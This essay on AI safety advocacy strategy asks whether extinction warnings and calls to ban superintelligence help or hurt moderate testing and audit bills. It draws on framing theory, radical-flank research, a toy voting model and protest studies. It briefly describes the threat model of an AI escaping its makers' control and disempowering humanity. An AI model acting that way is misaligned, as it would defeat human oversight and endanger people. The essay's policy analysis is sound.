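# Do Warnings of Extinction Help or Hurt Moderate AI Safety Policy?

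## The question and the distinctions it needs

People who want governments to oversee artificial intelligence disagree about how to argue for it. Some warn of human extinction, arguing that a future AI system more capable than its makers could escape their control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others warn of nearer dangers, such as biological weapons, fraud or lost jobs. Many of the measures both groups propose to lawmakers are moderate, letting companies keep developing AI provided that they test their models, report accidents or admit outside auditors. The dispute is over whether warnings of extinction, and the calls for a ban that often accompany them, make lawmakers and the public more or less willing to accept such measures.

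Suppose a lobbyist has to make this choice before a single meeting with a legislator about a bill that requires safety tests, like the one Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Their bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit details of their models to the Department of Energy for testing and approval before release, according to the magazine Reason (2025). A memo described in Axios's *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) lists "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" among the incidents that officials would study, and Reason reports that the bill's list also includes damage to civil liberties and the labour market. The lobbyist could therefore open with extinction, weapons or jobs and still describe the bill accurately.

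The advocate can choose how to open the meeting but controls very little else. The legislator may have walked past a protest that morning, or have a constituent who wants all AI research stopped. Whether the advocate's own extinction warning helps the testing bill is therefore a separate question from whether other people's warnings and demands help it while the advocate talks about fraud. It is easy to cite research on one question as if it settled the other.

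### Frames, moderate proposals and radical flanks

An advocate who chooses which danger to emphasize is choosing a frame. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. What the frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. One of Entman's examples is AIDS policy in the United States. Most people supported the rights of those with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health, though neither wording need have been false.

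In an extinction frame, the case for AI policy is that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In a bioweapons frame, it is that AI could help people make biological weapons. In a present-harms frame, it is that AI is already doing visible damage, such as lost jobs, harm to children, bias or fraud.

A moderate proposal is a measure that lets AI development continue under conditions such as testing, disclosure, incident reporting or audits. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules of this kind in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The category is broad, and its boundary with radical demands, which call for stopping or banning a line of AI development, is unclear. By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at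 a given time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain in capability, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill therefore includes part of a radical demand but otherwise lets development continue.

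A radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands, tactics or claims are more extreme than those of its moderate part. Sociologists call it a positive radical flank effect when radicals increase the moderates' support, money or success, and a negative one when they reduce it. Moderates may look milder beside radicals, or the public may lump the two together. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) connects these possibilities to what psychologists call contrast and assimilation.

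### Claim, demand and tactic

Talk of "extremism" in AI safety tends to conflate extreme claims, radical demands and radical tactics, though a person can adopt any one of these without the others. An extreme claim is a statement about the world, such as that AI may kill everyone. A radical demand is a request to the authorities, such as to ban superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at essentially every mental task). A radical tactic is a way of applying pressure, such as a blockade or violence.

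Two open letters show the gap between the first and the second. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised a letter that acknowledged the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* treats the 2025 letter as building on the 2023 one. But someone could sign the 2023 letter and still think a ban unworkable. The 2025 letter also gives several reasons for a ban, starting with economic obsolescence and listing extinction last.

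The tactics people support are distinct from both their claims about extinction risk and the policies they demand. In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk from AI. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a group that warns of extinction and campaigns for a pause, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, while people on social media with no visible connection to AI safety cheered the attacker on.

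Sociologists of protest make a similar distinction. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, separate diagnostic framing (what is wrong and who is to blame) from prognostic framing (what to do about it) and motivational framing (why anyone should join in). Some of the research they review suggests that a diagnosis narrows the remedies a group regards as reasonable. An advocate who says that AI may kill everyone will feel some pull towards a ban, and listeners may expect one. But people who share a diagnosis can still favor different remedies. American opponents of the death penalty agreed on what was wrong but divided into a wing that wanted abolition and a wing of litigators who tried to save their clients one by one.

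The distinction also limits what an AI advocate can learn from research on radical flanks. Simpson and colleagues separately varied the tactics and agenda of a fictitious animal-rights group. The agenda was a demand, either for better conditions on factory farms or for an end to all human use of animals. They did not vary how frightening the group's claims were. Their results therefore apply fairly directly to a call to ban superintelligence or a blockade of an AI company's offices, but only by analogy to a person who warns of extinction and then asks for an audit.

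In September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals told the leaders of the US Senate that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published, requests binding government standards, independent evaluations and mandatory audits, but not a ban. The same warning could support an even milder policy, such as a law that only makes companies disclose their safety plans.

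The reverse combination also occurs. In June 2026 more than 520 groups asked Congress for a nationwide halt to the approval and construction of very large data centres. Their stated reasons, in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), were pollution, strained water supplies, higher electricity prices and lost jobs. Such a halt would constrain frontier AI more than any disclosure law, even though it applies to buildings rather than to AI research.

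AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, is an example of a group that makes moderate proposals to address present harms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out its programme, which includes tools for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights.

| | Moderate proposal | Radical demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction among the stated dangers** | Letter to the Senate: binding standards, independent evaluations, audits (ARI) | Prohibition on superintelligence until science and the public agree (Future of Life Institute) |
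| **Present harm** | Assessments of effects on fundamental rights (Loi and colleagues) | National halt to new large data centres (Food & Water Watch) |

Some of the actors occupy more than one cell. The Future of Life Institute runs the campaign to prohibit superintelligence and also signed the September letter to the Senate. Simpson and colleagues define a radical flank as a discrete group within a movement, but the institute is radical in the campaign and moderate in the Senate letter. A legislator will therefore find it harder to tell the flanks apart than in the textbook case.

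The bioweapons frame fits neither row well. It resembles a present harm in that the culprit is human, governments already try to control this kind of weapon, and the legislator need not believe that software could acquire aims of its own. Yet an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than fraud or layoffs. It also lies in the future, as extinction does, so the advocate is asking for precaution and cannot point to victims. Which frame it resembles more depends on the scenario described. A terrorist with a chatbot is a familiar sort of security problem, while a plague that ends civilisation is effectively an extinction frame. A finding that extinction messages succeed or fail therefore does not show whether the bioweapons message would.

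### Four views on strategy

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people should say what they actually believe about the danger, because listeners pick up on shame, and a speaker who treats the belief as embarrassing teaches others to do the same. Soares also argues that understatement makes listeners suspicious. He thinks a California bill was poorly received because it asked for annual reports, which someone who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for. He also considers it timid to warn about bioweapons if the speaker's real fear is superintelligence. Soares says speakers can be blunt without being rude, and he is happy for them to cooperate with a senator wherever their interests overlap.

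Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal. At one dinner, a guest suggested that AI might help Iranians build nuclear material, and an elected official replied that superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" was the bigger worry. The authors approached seven national security professionals about their book, and five praised it strongly. Soares admits that the sample is filtered in some ways, and praising a book is also different from voting for a testing bill.

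Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, is less worried by the word "extinction" than by efforts to build a popular movement around it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that AI safety already has credible experts and a public that leans towards regulation, and that a movement would put both at risk. Opponents would blame the experts for the protesters' worst moments, and could do so more easily where both groups have the same funders. Politicians treat public support as a sign of a wider mood, so they would discount it if they suspected it was manufactured. A movement also needs simple, lasting demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Leicht grants that vocal activists can help moderates when people see the two as clearly distinct, but thinks people are very unlikely to see them that way here. The signatures on the September letter give that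 doubt some support. Leicht would prefer small organisations that speak for a narrow constituency, such as young people or artists.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but object to reasoning in which a small probability of extinction, multiplied across endless future generations, outweighs anything that happens to people now. In their view, treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They add that this focus suits AI companies, since a distant catastrophe threatens no current business model. Experiments could test the claim about attention by showing people an extinction message and then asking how much they care about bias or jobs. Testing the claim about resources would instead require a study of grants and budgets.

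The essay in Transformer, written after the attack on Altman's house, argues that AI safety advocates have talked mainly to one another and should join people who worry about jobs, children and local data centres rather than compete with them. Those worries "may be the gateway that gets x-risk on the table" (x-risk means existential risk). The essay reports Leicht's fear that a movement about everything would end up dropping extinction, and replies that extinction may need a coalition to get a hearing at all. It concedes that no hard numbers show that a broader movement would make AI regulation easier to pass.

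### What would count as success

Part of this quarrel comes from people watching different results. Soares's stories concern officials in private, the Transformer essay is about getting crowds onto the street, and Leicht worries about credibility in policymakers' offices. Researchers, for their part, have measured at least six outcomes:

- concern, or how worried people say they are;
- support for a policy when somebody describes it to them;
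- willingness to act, by signing a petition, writing to a representative or joining a march;
- salience, the weight people give the issue compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it (Entman uses the word more narrowly, for how noticeable a piece of information is);
- a legislator's engagement, which runs from taking a meeting to sponsoring a bill;
- a law passed.

Greater concern doesn't always lead to more action, and can even work against it. In Benford's research on American campaigners for nuclear disarmament, which Benford and Snow summarise, activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the threat came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they relied on appeals to duty to keep going.

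Support can be broad but shallow. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum essay by a technology founder, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The founder complains that federal policy kept removing obstacles for the industry anyway, and suggests that the reason is salience. Lobbyists do best while an issue is technical and gets little attention, and voters' preferences begin to matter once candidates have to answer for the issue at town halls. That is plausible, but it also implies that a modest testing bill might pass because few people had heard of it, and that a campaign that drew attention to the issue could mobilize the bill's opponents as well as its supporters.

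Legislators' private views may also differ from what they say in public. Some members of Congress praised Soares's book in private, but at the time of the essay none of them would endorse it publicly. Even open support may not lead to a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A researcher who counted only committee votes would call that a good summer for moderate proposals, even though none of the bills had become law.

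## How an extreme position could change the fate of a moderate one

If the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill became law in a year of protests for a ban on superintelligence, the protesters would probably take some of the credit, and their critics would say it had passed in spite of them. The vote alone could not show who was right, because radicals can help or hurt a moderate bill in different ways, sometimes several at once. But each should leave evidence in what legislators think the bill does or in what they expect to happen after the vote.

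### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose AI policy is scored by strictness from 0 (no rules, the status quo) to 10 (a ban). A legislator who prefers light rules, at 2, has to vote on a moderate bill at 4.5. The legislator picks whichever option is closer to 2. The status quo is 2 away and the bill is 2.5 away, so the bill narrowly loses.

Now activists start to demand a ban, which with a few exemptions would be a 9 on the scale. The table lists four ways their demand could matter to this legislator. "Cost" is the distance between the outcome and the legislator's ideal, averaged when more than one outcome is possible.

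| Effect of the demand for a ban | Cost of rejecting the bill | Cost of passing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.5 | Bill loses |
| Contrast: the bill looks like a 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Bill wins |
| Assimilation: the bill looks like a 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Bill loses by more |
| Bargaining pressure: rejection carries a 20% risk of the ban | 3.0 | 2.5 | Bill wins |
| Slippery slope: passage carries a 10% risk of the ban | 2.0 | 2.95 | Bill loses |

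Real laws differ in more than strictness, and few legislators calculate like this. Still, the same demand, made to the same legislator, can cause the bill to pass or to fail.

### Contrast and assimilation

Contrast makes the bill look milder and assimilation makes it look stricter, though not a word of it has changed.

Bless and Schwarz (2010) have a model of when to expect assimilation and when to expect contrast. They argue that anyone who evaluates something needs a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with. Information produces assimilation when it becomes part of the picture and contrast when it becomes part of the standard. Where it goes depends partly on whether it seems representative of the thing being evaluated, whether people think some irrelevant influence brought it to mind, and whether conversational norms make it appropriate to use.

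A legislator who believes that AI safety groups really want a ban will therefore tend to see their audit bill as part of the same agenda, while one who thinks the ban is somebody else's idea will tend to compare the bill with it. On this account, groups that advocate both, such as the Future of Life Institute, should make assimilation more likely. Timing may matter too. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to contrast radicals with moderates when they learn about them in quick succession, and that a longer gap lets the two impressions merge.

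Researchers can test for either effect by telling only some people about the radicals, then asking everyone how strict the bill is. Simpson and colleagues measured a contrast effect from radical tactics in roughly this way. But someone who has just read about a ban may call an audit bill "mild" because they now apply the word to more policies, even though they understand the bill exactly as before. Factual questions, such as whether the bill would let officials stop a company from releasing a model, help separate a change in wording from a change in understanding.

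### The compromise effect

A proposed ban could also help a moderate bill by making it the middle option, even if everyone agrees on how strict the bill is. The evidence comes from research on shopping. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 students to choose among calculators, televisions, apartments and other goods, and varied which options each student saw. In five product categories, an option's share of the choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle of the set than when it was not. Nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant.

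The apartment experiment is the best comparison with politics. Some students chose between an apartment 11 miles away with a condition score of 90 and one 6 miles away with a score of 75. Others also read about a third apartment, 1 mile away with a score of 60, which was unavailable. Among students who read about the third apartment, 66% chose the 6-mile one, compared with 50% when it was not the compromise. A ban with no chance of passing might help an audit bill in the same way.

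Simonson argues that the effect occurs because people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can best defend, and a middle option is easy to defend. If so, the effect should be stronger among people who have to justify their choices, as legislators do. Simonson concludes that it tends to be, but in the study of 372 students the difference was only 2.6 points and was not statistically significant.

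Simonson and Tversky proposed a more general principle, extremeness aversion, which holds that an option becomes more attractive when it is intermediate and less attractive when it is at an extreme. All of this comes from experiments on consumers, so applying it to bills is a conjecture. The conjecture is more plausible for legislators who have no settled view on AI than for those whose party has already told them how to vote. Evidence for it would be a bill gaining support relative to the status quo once a ban is also an option, even among people whose rating of the bill's strictness has not changed.

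### Bargaining pressure and the slippery slope

A legislator can see the bill accurately, dislike it, and still vote for it because rejecting it might lead to something worse. In the illustration, rejection leaves an 80% chance of the status quo, at a distance of 2 from the legislator's preferred policy, and a 20% chance of the ban, at a distance of 7. The average distance is 3.0, which is worse than the bill's 2.5.

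*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016), a paper about activists and companies, separates this kind of leverage from the tendency of moderates to look more appealing beside radicals. It reports an online game in which two companies had technology for tracking internet users. A cooperative activist would endorse one of them in return for a stronger privacy policy, and the endorsement protected that company from a confrontational activist's hacking campaign. The companies competed for the endorsement by offering to give up revenue. As the threatened harm rose from $30 to $45 and then $52, their offers rose too, though they stayed $8 to $14 below the theory's predictions. Players' opinions of the activists, including how extreme they seemed, had little effect.

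The rise in offers is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers dropped any player who lowered an offer when the harm went up, reasoning that the player had probably made a mistake or misunderstood the game, so the remaining data could hardly have shown a fall. The players also knew how much harm they faced, whereas a legislator may well doubt that a ban could ever pass. More surprisingly, 32% of the cooperative activists paid nothing towards the confrontational campaign, even though they would have profited from a $10 contribution, which suggests that moderates may not always notice that they depend on radicals.

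The slippery slope works in the opposite direction, because a legislator who would accept the bill as written may fear that it leads to a ban later. An agency that can block dangerous models might slowly widen its definition of danger, and the SAFE AI Act's power to limit growth in capability makes that fear more concrete. In the illustration, a 10% risk of a later ban raises the downside of passing the bill from 2.5 to 2.95. The same fear can cancel a gain from contrast. A bill that looks like a 3.8 wins without that risk, but a 4% chance that it leads to the ban is enough to defeat it.

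The two fears can also meet in one legislator. Let *p* be the chance of the ban if the bill fails and *q* the chance if it passes. Rejecting the bill then costs 2 + 5*p*, passing it costs 2.5 + 4.5*q*, and the bill wins only if

*p* > 0.1 + 0.9*q*.

With the table's figures of 20% and 10%, the bill barely meets the condition, at 2.95 against 3.0. But if a ban is equally likely whether or not the bill passes, no probability below 100% meets it. Radicals give moderates leverage over this legislator only if passing the moderate bill makes the ban less likely. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes a similar problem for companies, which may make a deal with a moderate group only to find that the most radical activists continue their campaign. If campaigners would keep demanding a ban after an audit law passed, the law would give legislators little relief unless it took away much of the campaigners'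 support.

If bargaining pressure is at work, the bill should get more support from people who think a ban is likely if it is rejected. If the slippery slope is at work, the bill should get less support from people who think a ban is likely if it passes, and that support should recover when drafters add an expiry date or a firm limit on the regulator's powers.

### Attention, and the use opponents make of it

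Radicals may help moderates by getting the subject into the news. If protesters blockade an AI company's office, for example, the reporters who cover it might call a think tank that has an audit bill ready. This effect, called agenda-setting, mainly influences whether the bill gets a vote. It doesn't change any of the distances in the illustration, so a bill that would lose by 2.5 to 2 would still lose, only sooner.

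Attention can also change whose ideal policy determines a legislator's vote. If constituents place the best policy at 3, the status quo is 3 away from that point and the bill only 1.5, so a legislator who starts to follow them switches from no to yes. Evidence for agenda-setting would be a rise in coverage, hearings and mentions of the moderates' proposals after a radical action, with little change in what people think of those proposals once they have read them.

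Opponents of regulation can use the same attention. Simpson and colleagues point out that leaders of a counter-movement may try to persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group, which could weaken or even reverse a positive flank effect. Both the opponents' campaign and the radicals' behavior then lead legislators to assimilate the moderate position to the extreme one or see it as a slippery slope. The damage should therefore be greater where opponents pay for advertisements linking the two groups than in places that had the same protests without the advertisements. It should also shrink when moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals. A survey experiment that describes two activist groups but not their opponents will miss these effects and probably overstate how useful radicals are.

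### The Overton window

People who defend radical demands often say that such demands "shift the Overton window". The window is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, who developed the idea in the 1990s. Lehman (2009), Overton's colleague and the center's president, explains that policies on any subject can be ordered from less free to more free. The window is the range of neighboring policies in that order that are politically acceptable at a given time. In Lehman's account, social and political change moves the window, while politicians mostly react to it and only rarely move it themselves.

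In *The Overton Window*, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, Lehman writes that there is "no single mechanism" for shifting the window, though it always involves persuading people to prefer or at least accept a new policy. Lehman's account does not include the theory that extreme proposals drag the window towards them. Lehman also says that the window's exact edges are a judgement call and that the idea is imperfect but helpful.

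The window is a metaphor for what politicians can safely support, and it doesn't explain how that changes. Its closest equivalent in the illustration is the range of bills that the legislator would prefer to the status quo, which runs from 0 to 4. The moderate bill, at 4.5, is just outside. Contrast brings the bill inside by making it look like a 3.8, without changing the range. Persuasion does so by moving the legislator's ideal. If the ideal rose from 2 to 2.5, the range would extend to 5. The phrase "shifting the window" covers both, but the effect of contrast might fade once the protest is forgotten, whereas a legislator whose mind has changed may go on to support other bills.

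### When moderates make too little look like enough

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, worries about the reverse case, in which moderates spoil the chances of a stronger measure. His essay *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* argues that someone who wants to discredit a sensible position can make it look radical by inventing a new moderate one. The essay illustrates this with explorers in a cave that has begun to collapse. Some want to press on for treasure and others want to leave at once. The moderates suggest helmets and a slower descent, and tell everyone not to let the "cave doomers" distract them. A large rock then falls, which might have led the group to turn back. Instead, the moderates finally persuade the reckless explorers to put on helmets.

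Lermen's argument applies extremeness aversion in the other direction, with the moderate option weakening the extreme one. If people prefer middle options, an audit bill may draw support from a ban as well as from having no rules. Whether that is a loss depends on how dangerous the cave is and what the party would otherwise have done, both of which the parable assumes. If the roof is coming down, helmets are a fatal distraction. If the danger is smaller, or if the party would otherwise have gone on without helmets, the moderates have done some good.

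The closest experimental evidence concerns voluntary action by companies. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that modest voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This gives companies a reason to adopt such programs. In a theoretical model by Egorov and Harstad (2017), companies that face an active regulator restrain themselves to pre-empt public regulation, and the possibility of self-regulation leads to delays.

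Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, however, suggest that public support for a law can rise when companies announce that they are adopting the practice it would require, although the effect varies with people's politics. These results may be compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues, because the law in the two studies required what the companies were already doing, whereas the rules that lost support in Malhotra's work went well beyond what companies had done. If that explains the difference, a modest step increases support for a law that matches it but reduces support for a stricter one, which is close to what Lermen fears.

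Unlike a voluntary promise, an audit law creates officials, records and legal powers that a later, stricter law could build on. People who oppose audits as a slippery slope expect this to happen, while Lermen expects moderate measures to replace stronger ones. They can't both be right about the net effect of the same bill. A researcher could test this by measuring support for stricter measures before and after a moderate law passes, or by comparing support for a ban when it is offered alone and when it is offered alongside an audit bill.

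### How a frame differs from a flank

While a flank works through other people's demands and behavior, a frame changes which problem the legislator thinks the bill solves, and so which remedy seems to fit. If the advocate for the testing bill opens with bioweapons, testing is an obvious remedy, since evaluators can check whether a model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen. If the advocate opens with lost jobs, testing fits less well, because a model could pass every safety test and still replace an accountant. The legislator may ask about retraining. If the advocate opens with extinction, the legislator may wonder whether any test could catch a system clever enough to escape control, and conclude that the bill doesn't address the problem.

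On the scale, a persuasive frame moves the legislator's ideal. The legislator prefers the moderate bill to the status quo once that ideal passes 2.25, halfway between the two. Even a legislator whom the extinction argument moves to 8 prefers the bill, which is 3.5 away, to the status quo, which is 8 away. This supports using extinction warnings, but the scale makes them look better than they are because it assumes that a bill at 4.5 delivers some of whatever the legislator wants. A legislator who decides that audits do nothing to prevent extinction will see the bill as paperwork, and one who finds the warning absurd may trust the advocate less about everything else.

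The same speech can frame one group's request and also act as a radical flank for another group. A campaigner who warns a senator of extinction and then asks for audits is framing that request. If the evening news shows the speech, the campaigner also becomes part of the radical flank of a different group that wants audits because of fraud. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the bill and the warning fixed and varying only whether the warning comes from the group that wants the bill or from somebody else.

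### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

Campaigners care most about support for the bill, but several mechanisms push support in the same direction. To tell most of these mechanisms apart, researchers also need to know how strict people think the bill is, and what happens to the effect when people learn that a ban has no chance of passing, now or later.

| Mechanism | Support for the moderate bill | Perceived strictness of the bill | Effect when a ban has no chance |
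|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Rises | Falls | Remains |
| Assimilation, with or without opponents' help | Falls | Rises | Remains |
| Compromise effect | Rises | Same | Remains |
| Bargaining pressure | Rises | Same | Disappears |
| Slippery slope | Falls | Same | Disappears |
| Agenda-setting | Same at first, but a vote is likelier | Same | Remains |
| Frame | Rises or falls with the fit between problem and remedy | Same | Remains |

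A change of frame should also show up when researchers ask people what problem the bill is meant to solve.

Contrast, assimilation and the compromise effect are habits of judgement, so they should appear in ordinary survey respondents. Bargaining pressure acts on people who can make concessions, so a poll of the public could miss it even if it were the main reason legislators gave way. A survey could also find no average change in support because the ban made the bill look milder to some respondents and stricter to others. Their ratings of the bill's strictness should then be more spread out than those of people who never heard about the ban.

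## Observational studies of radical flanks in past movements

Researchers study how radicals affected moderates in real movements by comparing years before and after the radicals appeared, campaigns with and without radicals, or people who noticed the radicals and people who did not. Because the researchers did not control who was exposed to the radicals, something else may explain any difference they find.

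### Donations to civil rights organisations

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", doubted the common belief that Black militants in the American civil rights movement provoked a white backlash that hurt the moderates too. He reasoned that a backlash should show up in civil rights organisations' accounts, so he examined them and published the results in an article in 1984 and a book in 1988. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book, explains that Haines traced money from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations and government to seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. The organisations ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

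The moderate civil rights groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income jumped in the 1960s. After 1965, donations to SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical of the seven groups, fell. Funding for the movement grew roughly five to seven times, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*, and moderates such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) got more of the new money than the radicals did.

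This is fairly good evidence against a backlash among donors, though Morgan notes that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. It is weaker evidence that the militants caused the gain. A movement that starts to win court cases and fill the news will attract both donations and recruits who think it is moving too slowly. The radicals would then be partly a result of the moderates' success, and donations would rise alongside militancy even if the militants hadn't caused the increase. The fall in giving to SNCC after 1965 is also ambiguous. Donors who disliked its new militancy may have given to the NAACP instead, which would have raised the moderates' income without increasing the movement's total.

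### Armed groups beside unarmed campaigns

Another objection to Haines is that money is only a means to an end. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) raise it in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, and instead measured whether campaigns achieved their aims. They studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to remove a government, end an occupation or secede, and recorded whether an armed group was active in the same country at the time. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and probably would not have done so by chance or through others' efforts alone.

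Chenoweth and Schock found that 22 of the 48 campaigns with an armed group alongside succeeded (46%), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60%). The difference could well be chance (*p* = 0.136). The success rate was 41% where the armed group had emerged from inside the movement and 53% where the two were separate. After controlling for factors such as how democratic the country was, they found no reliable effect in either direction.

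Chenoweth and Schock did find a difference in turnout. After adjusting for the size of the country, campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without. Turnout was one of the best predictors of success, and when the statistical model included it, the estimated disadvantage of having an armed flank shrank from about 15 percentage points to 3. An armed flank may weaken a campaign by keeping ordinary people at home. Alternatively, members may be more likely to take up arms when their campaign fails to draw a crowd. Chenoweth and Schock raise this second possibility themselves and regard it as perhaps the most troubling problem with their data.

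To establish the order of events, Chenoweth and Schock looked closely at four campaigns in which low turnout could not have produced the armed group. In the Philippines in the 1980s, a communist insurgency probably made the unarmed opposition to Ferdinand Marcos more acceptable to the country's elite and to the US government, but it also gave Marcos an excuse for repression, and they judge that the two effects roughly cancelled out. They see a weak negative effect in Burma in 1988, a strong negative one in South Africa from 1952 to 1961, and a weak positive one in South Africa from 1983 to 1994. All four campaigns had armed flanks, however, so we cannot tell from comparing them how any would have gone without one.

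This research has limited relevance to AI policy because every campaign in the data made an extreme demand, and the campaigns differed in whether somebody nearby was using weapons. The findings therefore bear on the attack on Altman's house but hardly at all on a petition to ban superintelligence. *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2023), a later review of the field, concludes that organised armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances of success, while unarmed collective violence has more ambiguous effects. Extreme language may work differently. Chenoweth and Schock cite Rohlinger's research on the American anti-abortion movement, which found that moderate organisations could benefit from the harsher rhetoric of more rigid ones but had to distance themselves once those groups turned violent. This is one of the few findings in the literature about what radicals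 say, as opposed to what they do or demand.

Chenoweth and Schock also object that most of the positive findings come from studies that each examine a single movement, usually a liberal one in the United States. Scholars write about famous movements, and a movement whose radicals frightened people away in its first year is unlikely to become famous. The sociologist William Gamson avoided this problem by drawing 53 groups at random from those that had challenged the American political order between 1800 and 1945. As Chenoweth and Schock report, Gamson found that less militant organisations were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same interests. Chenoweth and Schock's own sample of 106 cases is more prone to this bias because it includes only campaigns that became major.

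### A radical demand: divestment from fossil fuels

Bill McKibben's campaign is a closer precedent for the call to ban superintelligence, because it made a radical demand without using violence. McKibben, an American writer and activist, and his organisation 350.org pressed large institutions such as universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, then both at the University of Michigan, asked whether the campaign had changed the public debate about climate change in the United States and, if so, whether it had helped or tarnished more moderate voices. Vox (2017) reported on their research before the paper appeared in the journal *Organization & Environment*.

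In a summary published by Resilience, Schifeling and Hoffman call the divestment campaign's objective "largely impossible to fulfill" but credit the campaign with widening the debate and making progressive proposals more viable. It helped ideas that already existed. Hoffman says in the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* that few journalists had been writing about stranded assets (fossil fuel reserves that may lose their value before anyone burns them) or about cap-and-trade, in which a government limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. Coverage of divestment brought attention to both.

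The result looks like the agenda-setting that some advocates of a ban on superintelligence hope for. But Schifeling and Hoffman also found that arguments more radical than divestment, such as blaming capitalism for the lack of progress, did less to shape the debate. One possible reason is that divestment and the moderate proposals shared the vocabulary of financial risk. If so, a call to ban superintelligence should bring much more attention to bills about testing for loss of control than to bills about fraud.

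The comparison needs care for two reasons. McKibben's demand was addressed to investors, so a member of Congress could support cap-and-trade without seeming to take a step towards divestment. A ban on superintelligence would come from the same legislature that is considering audits, so supporting audits could look like a step towards a ban. Hoffman's remark about journalists also needs context. The House had passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, before the divestment campaign began, so the idea had already been in the news and dropped out of it. Some of the later attention may have returned without McKibben. Even if he caused all of it, more newspaper articles about a policy do not show that it gained votes.

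### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

For most of a week in November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and halted traffic. The group wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Social Change Lab, a non-profit research organisation, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample on 4 November, before the protests began. YouGov surveyed the same people again from 14 to 21 November, and 1,415 of the 1,741 responded. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the research in a journal in 2024.

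Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, was the moderate group. The share of people who supported it rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, but Social Change Lab puts more weight on changes within individuals. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. This is what the experiments by Simpson and colleagues would predict, and it was found in a large sample and involved a real protest and a real moderate group.

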